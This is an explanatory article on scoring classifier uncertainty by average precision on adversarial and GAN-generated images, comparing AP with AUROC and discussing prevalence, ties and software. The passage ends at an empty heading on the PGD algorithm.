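# Scoring uncertainty estimates by average precision on adversarial and GAN-generated images

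## Uncertainty scores and the detection task

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including aeroplane, cat and truck. ImageNet usually has a thousand. The list normally has no "none of these" option, so a classifier for cats and dogs will label a photograph of a teapot as one or the other. Uncertainty estimation tries to get another number from the classifier, one that is higher when the prediction is less trustworthy.

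One way to test an uncertainty score is to mix ordinary test images with suspect images, on which the classifier should be uncertain, then sort them all from most to least uncertain and measure how close to the top the suspect images land. Average precision measures this by calculating, at each suspect image in the list, the share of images up to and including that one that are suspect, and then averaging those shares. The suspect images are either adversarial images, which are real photographs with small changes computed to mislead the classifier, or fakes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to produce images resembling its training photographs. Deng and colleagues proposed using average precision with these two kinds of images in their 2020 and 2021 preprints on BayesAdapter, a method for turning an ordinary trained network into a Bayesian one.

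### Softmax confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and most of the field calls that probability the network's confidence, as does *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The probabilities sum to one for every image, including images that belong to no class. Because of the exponential, modest differences between logits produce lopsided probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits gives the class with the larger one a probability of 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of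 handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it predicted.

Training also pushes confidence up. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower that loss by making its probabilities more extreme, and a large network has the capacity to do so. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. Late in training, the loss on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities became less accurate even though it classified more images correctly.

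Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that as an input is scaled up, a ReLU network's softmax output for one class tends to 1, barring an unlikely tie. A network with ReLU units (which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero) is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters one region and stays there, and every logit then changes linearly with the multiplier. The logit with the largest slope therefore increases its lead over the others without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. It explains why these networks tend toward high confidence,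 but it does not prove that they will give a high-confidence prediction for any particular photograph.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image is one drawn from a different source than the classifier's training data, though whether adversarial and generated images qualify is disputed. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs learns features that do that. If an aeroplane happens to show a feature typical of dogs, the network may classify it as a dog with high confidence, because training did not require it to learn what distinguishes aeroplanes. Uncertainty about which label fits is different from uncertainty about whether the image comes from the training distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no better scoring rule can fix the mistake of inferring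 the second from the first. Yet the inference often works in practice, since Hendrycks and Gimpel found that unfamiliar images tend to get lower maximum probabilities than familiar ones, even where the probabilities are far too high if taken at face value.

### Getting several predictions for one image

A single network gives a single set of probabilities for an image. But many different settings of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would fit the training data about equally well, and these settings may give different predictions for an unusual image. Bayesian methods describe these settings with a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so people draw a handful of samples from an approximation. There are four common ways to do this.

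Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest to set up. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on at test time and ran the same image through the network repeatedly, with a different random subset switched off in each pass. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a comparison of OOD detectors, uses 20 passes, with a dropout rate of one half just before the final layer.

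Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, built deep ensembles by training the same architecture several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the images. They recommend five networks by default. Training five networks takes five times as much compute as training one, but Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, still call ensembles the de facto gold standard.

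A variational Bayesian network stores a distribution for every weight instead of a single value. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a practical training algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight, doubling the number of parameters. The training loss balances fit to the data against distance from a prior distribution chosen in advance. To make a prediction, the network samples a set of weights and runs the image through them. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, warn that variational methods, including dropout, can badly underestimate uncertainty. The objective penalises the approximation for putting probability where the true posterior has none, but not for missing places where the posterior has some.

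The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes how to centre a Gaussian on the trained weights and set its covariance to the inverse of the loss's curvature there. The Gaussian is wider in directions where the loss changes less. The curvature matrix of a full network is enormous, so users approximate it or apply the method only to the last layer.

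### Maximum probability, predictive entropy, mutual information

Suppose one of these methods has supplied $T$ samples, and sample $t$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_t(k)$. Write $\bar p(k)$ for the average over samples. A detector needs a single number per image, the uncertainty score, and three choices are standard. The simplest comes from the maximum probability, turned round so that higher means more uncertain:

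$$u(x) = 1 - \max_k \bar p(k)$$

Predictive entropy uses the whole averaged distribution:

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_k \bar p(k)\,\ln \bar p(k)$$

It is zero when all the probability sits on one class and reaches $\ln K$ when $K$ classes share it equally, which for ten classes is 2.30 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual samples, as in the version that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) writes out for dropout passes:

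$$\mathrm{MI} = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]$$

What remains after the subtraction is disagreement. Two samples and two classes are enough to see it.

| The two samples | Average | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy of the samples | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
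| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average, so they also have the same maximum probability and predictive entropy. Their mutual information differs because in one row two fairly confident networks predict different classes, while in the other both networks are uncertain. The bottom row is a difficult case for detection because if the image is fake and both samples confidently assign it the same class, mutual information is zero and predictive entropy is low.

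Rearranging the equation shows that predictive entropy is the sum of the mean entropy and the mutual information. The mean entropy is usually interpreted as *aleatoric* uncertainty, the ambiguity in the image itself (a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7), and the mutual information as *epistemic* uncertainty, ignorance of the right weights, which more data would reduce. Schweighofer and colleagues collect objections to taking this interpretation too literally, including that the mean entropy over samples is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ambiguity.

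Mutual information is always zero for a single deterministic network, because with $T = 1$ the average is the sample and the two terms cancel for every image. All images then tie and cannot be ranked, so a comparison that includes such a network has to use its maximum probability or its entropy.

### Detection as a ranking

The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) define detection as a two-class problem on top of the original classifier. In-distribution images have label 0, OOD images have label 1, and the detector predicts 1 when the uncertainty score reaches a threshold. Researchers usually evaluate the score without setting a threshold. They compute it for every image in the mixed set, sort the images from most to least uncertain, and evaluate the ranking. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) is a typical example.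 It assigns label 0 to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and label 1 to the 26,032 test images of SVHN (photographs of house numbers), then ranks them all by mutual information.

Average precision depends only on how the uncertainty scores rank the images, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change the result. A high average precision therefore shows that a useful threshold may exist, but not where to set it.

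Average precision also requires choosing which class is positive, meaning the class to detect. In the evaluation described here, the positives are the adversarial or generated images and the negatives are the real, unmodified test images. Not everyone uses this convention, and the choice affects the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes and reported the area under the precision-recall curve, a close relative of average precision, for both choices. For the same classifier and images, it was 89% with the real CIFAR-10 images as positives and 97% with the scenes as positives. They also reported an AUROC of 95%, which does not depend on the choice. AUROC is the probability that a random positive ranks as more uncertain than a random negative, so chance is 50%. The classifier's maximum probability averaged 72% on the scenes, which is much too high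 as a measure of confidence but low enough, relative to the real images, to rank the scenes well.

Which uncertainty score works best depends on what the detector has to find. Theory favours mutual information for detecting unfamiliar images, because it measures epistemic uncertainty, the model's ignorance, which such images should expose. But when Schweighofer and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks on 16 pairings of a familiar and an unfamiliar dataset, a measure of epistemic uncertainty did best in only one. Predictive entropy was one of the two best scores on average. Epistemic measures did better when the unfamiliar images were moderately corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 photographs.

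*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports mutual information as the best choice for OOD detection, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.71 and 0.68 for the alternatives on one ImageNet test. The alternatives were two other epistemic measures, so this does not contradict Schweighofer and colleagues. Results can vary widely between scores, so a result is hard to interpret unless the score is named. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) sampled 500 sets of weights from one Bayesian network for CIFAR-10 and tried to detect images of textures. Predictive entropy reached an AUROC of 0.97 and mutual information 0.56, barely above chance. On handwritten digits, with the same number of training images, the two scores were within half a percentage point of each other. *Not Just How Much, But Where*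 (2026), which proposes a class-by-class version of mutual information, warns against treating any of these scores as a universally reliable detector.

### Detection and calibration

Calibration is the other common test of uncertainty. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured calibration separately from the response to unfamiliar images.

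A well-calibrated classifier can still fail to detect fakes. If it gives every real image a confidence of 0.9 and is right on nine in ten, it is perfectly calibrated on its test set, but it cannot detect any fakes if it gives them 0.9 too. A classifier that gives real images 0.6 and fakes 0.5 separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated if it classifies 95% of the real images correctly. Guo and colleagues recommend correcting calibration by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted constant. With two classes and a single network, this cannot change the order of images by maximum probability, though with more classes it can.

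Studies of calibration under changed conditions do not test detection. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a well-known experiment in which calibration error grows as the test images become more corrupted, with ensembles affected least. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the architectures best calibrated on familiar images were also best calibrated on a range of OOD benchmarks. Both results depend on comparing confidence with correct labels, and a GAN fake that shows no recognisable object has no correct label.

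### Why adversarial and generated images

The early test sets were easy. Hendrycks and Gimpel used other datasets and random noise, and their plain maximum-probability score already reached an AUROC of 97% for CIFAR-10 against Gaussian noise and 99% for digits against uniform noise. Scores that high leave little room to show that another method is better. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes far OOD images, which look nothing like the training set and are very easy to detect, from near OOD images, which are close to the training set's boundary and which a detector easily confuses with in-distribution images.

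Another weakness of random noise is that a network can do well on a sample of it and still be overconfident on images nearby. Hein and colleagues found this when they tried to reduce overconfidence by training networks to give uniform probabilities on noise images. A deliberate search could still find images close to the noise on which the networks made high-confidence predictions. They therefore searched for the worst case during training, using a version of projected gradient descent (PGD), the same iterative method that produces many adversarial images. Li and Gal had already used adversarial versions of handwritten digits to probe uncertainty in 2017. Their models' uncertainty rose on those images, which they took as a sign that the images lay outside the training distribution.

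GAN samples are difficult for a different reason: the generator learns to imitate images like those the classifier was trained on, so its output shares the colours, textures and often the objects of the real photographs. Before Hein and colleagues' work, other researchers had used generative models to supply training examples near the boundary of the real distribution. When such samples are used as test images, the negatives and positives are much closer together than house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs are.

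## How average precision scores a ranking

Once the images in the mixed test set are ranked by uncertainty score, average precision (AP) summarizes the ranking as one number, at most 1. AP is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because the same detector can get an AP of 0.90 on one test set and 0.24 on another, depending only on how many images of each kind are in the set.

### From a ranking to a number

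Suppose a detector flags every image whose uncertainty score reaches some threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are positives, meaning adversarial or generated. *Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of all positives that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of all negatives that it flags. As the threshold is lowered, the detector flags more images, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls.

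In these terms, AP is the mean of the precision at each positive. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{\text{pos}}\sum_{i=1}^{\text{pos}} \frac{i}{n_i}$$

Here pos is the number of positives and $n_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th positive, so $i/n_i$ is the precision when the threshold is set at that image.

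| Rank | Image | Precision at each positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 1/1 = 1 |
| 2 | negative | |
| 3 | positive | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| 4 | negative | |
| 5 | negative | |
| 6 | positive | 3/6 = 0.5 |

The mean of the three precisions is 0.722. AUROC is the fraction of the nine positive-negative pairs in which the positive ranks higher. The positive at rank 1 outranks three negatives, the one at rank 3 outranks two, and the one at rank 6 outranks none, so AUROC is 5/9, or 0.556.

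If each negative is replaced by ten negatives with the same score, the positives move to ranks 1, 12 and 33. Their precisions become 1, 2/12 and 3/33, and AP falls to 0.419. The positive ranks above the negative in 50 of the 90 pairs, so AUROC is still 0.556. The detector separates the two kinds of image as well as before, but AP falls because more negatives rank above the lower two positives.

Software usually calculates AP threshold by threshold. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, uses

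$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

where $P_j$ and $R_j$ are the precision and recall at the $j$-th threshold. When no two images share a score, each positive adds 1/pos to recall and the two formulas agree. The threshold version also covers ties.

### How prevalence enters

Precision mixes a property of the detector with a property of the test set. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, separates them, with TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and neg for the number of negatives:

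$$\text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot \text{neg}/\text{pos}}$$

Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 at some threshold. On 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, it flags 9,000 positives and 500 negatives, so precision is 0.95. On 1,000 positives and 50,000 negatives, it flags 900 positives and 2,500 negatives at the same threshold, so precision is 0.26.

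The formula works along the whole precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Williams trained a simple classifier on synthetic data, drew its curve for a balanced test set, and rescaled the curve to predict the one for ten negatives per positive. The prediction closely matched the curve from a real test set with that ratio. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) therefore recommends building a test set large enough to estimate the two rates well, then calculating precision for any ratio of interest. This seems like good advice for adversarial and generated images, since the experimenter chooses a benchmark's 1:1 ratio, which is probably far from what a deployed classifier would encounter.

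### What a random ranking scores

A random order spreads the positives evenly through the list, so precision stays near the overall share of positives at almost every depth. The chance level of AP is therefore this share, the prevalence $\pi = \text{pos}/(\text{pos}+\text{neg})$. It is 0.5 for 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, and 0.0196 for 1,000 positives and 50,000 negatives.

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, checked this by scoring random predictions at class ratios from 99:1 to 1:99, a hundred times each. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR, also written AUPRC or PR-AUC), which AP estimates, rose almost linearly with the share of positives, while AUROC stayed centred on 0.5. They caution that in a CIFAR-10 test where one class counts as normal and the other nine as anomalies, positives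 make up 90% of the images, so random guessing can produce a score of 0.90.

Prevalence is in fact slightly too low as a chance level. A positive counts itself when its precision is calculated, so a positive at rank 1 always has a precision of 1, however rare positives are. Averaging over all possible orders of $N = \text{pos}+\text{neg}$ images gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AP}] = \frac{\text{pos}-1}{N-1} + \frac{\text{neg}}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\right)$$

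For the six images above, the expected AP of a random order is 0.645, not 0.5, so their AP of 0.722 is only a little better than chance. The correction matters little for longer lists. Bestgen found it to be below 0.01 once the list has 600 items, and for 10,000 images of each kind it is about 0.0002.

### The AP floor

A detector can do worse than chance, but AP cannot reach zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out how low it can go. The worst ranking puts every negative above every positive. At the $i$-th positive, the list so far contains $i$ positives and all the negatives, so precision is $i/(i+\text{neg})$. The AP floor is the mean of these values:

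$$\mathrm{AP}_{\min} = \frac{1}{\text{pos}}\sum_{i=1}^{\text{pos}}\frac{i}{i+\text{neg}}$$

For a large test set, the sum becomes an integral over recall $r$:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\pi r}{1-\pi+\pi r}\,dr = 1+\frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

The expression inside the integral is the lowest possible precision at recall $r$, which occurs when the detector flags every negative. With 100 positives and 200 negatives, for instance, a detector with a recall of 0.6 can't have a precision of 0.2, because it would have to flag 60 positives and 240 negatives.

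The minimum average precision is 0.307 for 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, and 0.0099 for 1,000 positives and 50,000 negatives. When positives are rare, the minimum is about half the chance level. Boyd and colleagues point out that raising the prevalence of positives from 0.01 to 0.5, for example by discarding negatives, raises the minimum by about 0.3 with no change to the algorithm.

The floor matters most for interpreting low scores on balanced tests. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, an AP of 0.35 is close to the lowest possible. It means that the detector mostly ranks the fakes as *less* uncertain than the real photographs, not that it finds about a third of the fakes. In the nine-against-one CIFAR-10 test the floor is 0.74, so even a detector that ranks every positive below every negative gets a score that looks respectable.

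### Normalised AP and its limits

To make scores from different test sets more comparable, Boyd and colleagues subtract the floor and stretch what remains to the range from 0 to 1. They define this for the area under the curve, and the version for AP is

$$\mathrm{AP}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathrm{AP}-\mathrm{AP}_{\min}}{1-\mathrm{AP}_{\min}}$$

Boyd and colleagues normalised scores because researchers often report one mean over several tasks, and the tasks can have very different prevalences. In a film database they examined, about half the cases were positive on one task and about 5% on another. A score of 0.4 was worse than guessing on the first task and reasonably high on the second, but it contributes the same amount to a plain mean in either case. Normalising lowered the mean over the database's six tasks from 0.733 to 0.680. The same problem arises when someone averages AP over several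 kinds of fake image that appear in different numbers.

Normalising gives the worst and best possible rankings the same scores at any prevalence, but the scores in between still depend on prevalence. A random ranking gets 0.28 on a balanced set and 0.01 at 1:50. The detector with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 shows how much of this dependence remains. If it gives only two scores, one for flagged images and one for the rest, AP is the sum of two terms. At 1:1, these are 0.9 × 0.947 for the flagged images and 0.1 × 0.5 for the rest.

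| | 10,000 positives, 10,000 negatives | 1,000 positives, 50,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| AP floor | 0.307 | 0.0099 |
| Chance level | 0.500 | 0.0196 |
| AP of the detector | 0.903 | 0.240 |
| Normalised AP of the detector | 0.860 | 0.233 |
| AUROC of the detector | 0.925 | 0.925 |

Boyd and colleagues saw the same effect with a trained model. Its AUPR was 0.851 on a test set they had cut to one negative per positive, and 0.330 at the original ratio of 24 negatives per positive. After normalising, they got 0.785 and 0.316 and called the remaining difference disconcerting.

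Another option is to adjust AP so that zero marks chance performance instead of the lowest possible score. Boyd and colleagues reject this, partly because a detector worse than chance would get a negative score. That seems a minor drawback, and even an advantage when readers should notice a result below chance. But Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, and rescaling, and none removed the effect of prevalence. How quickly AP falls as positives get rarer depends on the shape of the detector's curve, so no correction based on prevalence alone can work for every detector.

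More promising approaches recalculate precision at a common ratio. Williams describes earlier proposals to do this, as well as a rescaled quantity called precision gain, which equals $1-\mathrm{FPR}/\mathrm{TPR}$ and so does not depend on the ratio. Readers of an existing paper usually have only the final AP and have to compare it with the chance level and the floor.

### AP against AUROC

Many papers justify AP, or AUPR, by saying that it is better than AUROC when one class greatly outnumbers the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR for this reason. They wrote that AUROC is not ideal when base rates differ greatly and that AUPR adjusts for them. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey covering both unfamiliar and adversarial images, also calls AUPR more informative when positives are rare. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited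 Supervision* (2026) argues that AUROC can be too optimistic because the false positive rate divides false alarms by a huge number of negatives.

In the 1:50 example, 2,500 false alarms are indeed only 5% of the negatives. But this doesn't inflate AUROC, which measures how well the detector separates the classes and is the same at any ratio. Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers on 10,000 cases with one, nine or 99 negatives per positive, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. The median AUROC was the same at every ratio, while AUPR changed drastically. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, state that there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading. In their view, AUPR is lower under imbalance because it measures something else.

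AUROC rises if the extra negatives are easier than the old ones. When Richardson and colleagues added copies of the lowest-scoring negative to a dataset, AUROC increased but AUPR did not change, because the new negatives all ranked below the positives. Some earlier simulations that seemed to show class imbalance inflating AUROC had changed the difficulty of the task as well as the class ratio.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found a neat way to compare the two metrics. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen positive, and let $F(t)$, the firing rate, be the share of all images that a detector flags with its threshold at $t$. Their first theorem is

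$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1-\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{AUPR} = 1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

The second line follows from the definition of precision. The detector wrongly flags a share $(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ of all images. Dividing this share by the firing rate gives the fraction of flagged images that are false alarms. Precision is one minus this fraction, and averaging precision over the positives gives the area.

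Both lines hold for the six images at the start of the section. At the three positives, the false positive rates are 0, 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 4/9, so AUROC is 5/9. The firing rates there are 1/6, 1/2 and 1. Dividing each false positive rate by its firing rate gives 0, 2/3 and 1, with a mean of 5/9. Half of that mean is 0.278, and subtracting it from one gives the AP of 0.722.

Apart from the fixed factor for prevalence, the metrics differ only in the firing rate. It is small near the top of the list, so dividing by it makes false alarms there count for more. A second theorem of McDermott and colleagues concerns correcting a ranking by swapping a negative with the positive directly below it. Every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, but a swap near the top raises AUPR by more than one lower down. In the six-image list, swapping ranks 2 and 3 raises AP from 0.722 to 0.833, while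 swapping ranks 5 and 6 raises it to 0.756. Either swap raises AUROC from 0.556 to 0.667.

The choice between AUROC and AUPR should depend on which errors matter, not on class imbalance alone. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when no particular use is planned, and when missing a positive is the more serious error. They warn against AUPR where fairness between groups matters, because it can favor improvements in groups with more positives. In one of their simulations, where 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, selecting for AUPR made the ranking worse for the group with 1% positives.

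Papers often make the popular version of the claim without citing a source that supports it. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation was a 2006 paper in which Davis and Goadrich argue that precision-recall curves can be more informative under imbalance, but not that the area under them is a better score.

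AP is still a reasonable choice when positives are rare and each alarm takes effort to investigate. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes a detector that catches every positive at a false positive rate of 1%, with one positive per hundred negatives. Half its alarms are false, which an analyst investigating them would notice, but the true and false positive rates don't show this unless the class ratio is also known. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a medical screening study with 471 negatives per positive, used AP as its main metric because a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list. It also reported AUROC and noted that AP is not comparable between datasets with different prevalences.

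AP can also make differences at the top of a ranking easier to see. Richardson and colleagues compared a leading method for predicting which parts of an antibody bind their target with a simple baseline. The leading method scored 0.89 to the baseline's 0.87 on AUROC, and 0.74 to 0.65 on AUPR. They suggest instead using a partial AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 0.1, which gave the leading method an advantage of 0.07 and does not depend on prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues object that any such cut-off involves an unstated assumption about how serious each kind of error is, and they object to AUPR for the same reason.

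AP can show a larger gap between two models without being better at telling them apart, because its random variation may also be larger. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) compared AUROC and AUPR by dividing each metric's sampling error by how much it changes as a model improves. AUROC was generally better at distinguishing models of similar quality, but AUPR was better when the models were already good and positives were rare.

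Class imbalance is not a reason to use average precision on a test with 10,000 images in each class. The remaining reason is that average precision gives extra weight to the top of the list, which suits a user who will inspect only the most suspicious images. Someone who wants to know whether a model's uncertainty generally rises on fakes would do better with AUROC, or with both.

### AUPR-In and AUPR-Out

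Unlike AUROC, AP depends on which class is positive, even if the two classes are the same size. If the three real images in the six-image list are the positives and the list is read from the bottom up, they are at ranks 2, 3 and 5. The precisions at those ranks are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5, so AP is 0.589 instead of 0.722.

Unequal class sizes usually make a bigger difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel call the two versions "In", with familiar images as positives, and "Out", with unfamiliar images as positives, and report a random detector's score beside each. Their classifier of handwritten digits, tested on a mixture of all their unfamiliar images, had an AUPR of 76% for In and 98% for Out. The random scores were 20% and 80%, so the lower AUPR for In doesn't mean a worse result. The same applies to their CIFAR-10 classifier tested on scenes, which scored 89% for In and 97% for Out, against random scores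 of 33% and 67%.

One of their text classifiers was trained on film reviews and tested with product reviews as the unfamiliar texts, which made up 11% of the test set. AUROC was 95%, the same as for CIFAR-10 against scenes, but AUPR for Out was 60%, compared with 97% for CIFAR-10 against scenes.

The term "AUPR" alone does not specify which class is positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) avoids this ambiguity by using the names AUPR-In and AUPR-Out. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines AUPR with familiar images as positives. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) treats unfamiliar items as positives and reports AP separately for each prevalence. In the evaluation with adversarial and generated images, AP corresponds to AUPR-Out.

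### Ties, interpolation and software

Mutual information gives every image the same uncertainty score when it is computed from a single deterministic network. Very confident networks also produce ties among some images, because single-precision arithmetic rounds any probability above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1.

If all images have the same score, the score contains no information about which are fake, so AP should equal the chance level. The scikit-learn formula gives this result because there is only one threshold, and the detector flags every image at it. Recall therefore goes from 0 to 1 in a single step, and the precision at that step is the prevalence. Similarly, AUROC counts a tied pair as half correct, so it is 0.5 when all scores are tied.

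Some programs break ties by the order in which the images are stored. Researchers often build the test set by joining a file of real images and a file of fakes. A score that ties every image then gets an AP of 1 if the fakes come first, and the lowest possible AP if the real images do. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, found that PerfMeas, a published package, handles ties this way.

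The other common problem is how software interpolates the precision-recall curve between thresholds. AP uses flat steps. Some tools draw straight lines instead, which is wrong because precision does not change linearly with recall within a group of tied images. Some also start the curve at a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, regardless of the data. A tool that does both gives an all-tied score an area of $(1+\pi)/2$. This is 0.75 on a balanced set, and 0.51 at 1:50, where the chance level is 0.02. The two-score detector from the table, with an AP of 0.24 at 1:50, would get 0.58.

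Linear interpolation between points on the precision-recall curve causes much less error when scores are continuous and almost never tie, as with most scores averaged over several networks. It is a bigger problem when comparing a method with many ties to one with few, because it favours the method with many ties.

Chen and colleagues examined ten tools that they estimated had been used in more than 3,000 published studies. They gave all ten the same predictions about which of 836,148 blood cells were of a certain type. The classifier answered only yes or no, so almost every cell was tied with many others. The tools returned six different values for AUPR, from 0.416 to 0.684. AP generally gave the smallest values and straight-line interpolation the largest. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC.

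The choice of tool can also change which method ranks first. Chen and colleagues used 14 combinations of tool and setting to rescore the 13 teams in a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy. One team came first under three combinations, tenth under four and last under seven. They advise authors to avoid linear interpolation and to state the tool, its version and its method.

Functions with the same name can calculate AP differently. Scikit-learn's documentation distinguishes AP, which it calculates with a step formula, from the area under the precision-recall curve found by linear interpolation. Before version 0.19, its AP function also used linear interpolation. Lightning AI's *Average Precision*, the documentation of another library, gives the same step formula but calls the result equivalent to AUPR.

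### Sampling error with few positives

AP is an average over the positives, so a test with few of them gives a noisy estimate. It is especially sensitive to errors at the top of the list. If one negative in a perfect ranking moves to rank 1, above every positive, AP drops from 1 to 0.80 with 10 positives, to 0.994 with 1,000, and to 0.999 with 10,000, regardless of the number of negatives. With 50,000 negatives, the same change would lower AUROC by only 1/50,000.

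Beam notes that precision-recall curves are imprecise when samples are small and imbalance is strong. AUROC can be imprecise too. When a random ranking contains a single positive, its AUROC is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and Hermary and colleagues warn that guessing can produce an AUROC of about 0.75 by chance.

*On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* gives formulas for how much a random ranking's AUPR varies, and *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) does the same for a version of AP that considers only the top $k$ items. These formulas help to judge whether a detector beats chance, but not whether it beats another detector.

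To estimate how much AUPR and AUROC depend on which images are in the test set, researchers can resample the images with replacement many times and recalculate both scores each time. Van Calster and colleagues did this 1,000 times for a model that predicts whether ovarian tumours are malignant, using a test set of 894 women, 434 of them with malignant tumours. AUPR was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 0.91, and AUROC was 0.91, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.93. A difference of 0.01 between two models would mean little on a test of that size. Resampling images doesn't capture the variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by retraining the network.

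## How PGD test images are made and why they can lower uncertainty

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier usually gets the new image wrong. The classifier scores well in a detection test if it is more uncertain about these images than about unmodified photographs. But PGD searches for images with a high loss, and the loss is highest where the classifier is confident and wrong. The classifier can therefore be less uncertain about PGD images than about unmodified ones, which lowers average precision (AP) below chance and towards its minimum.

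### The algorithm

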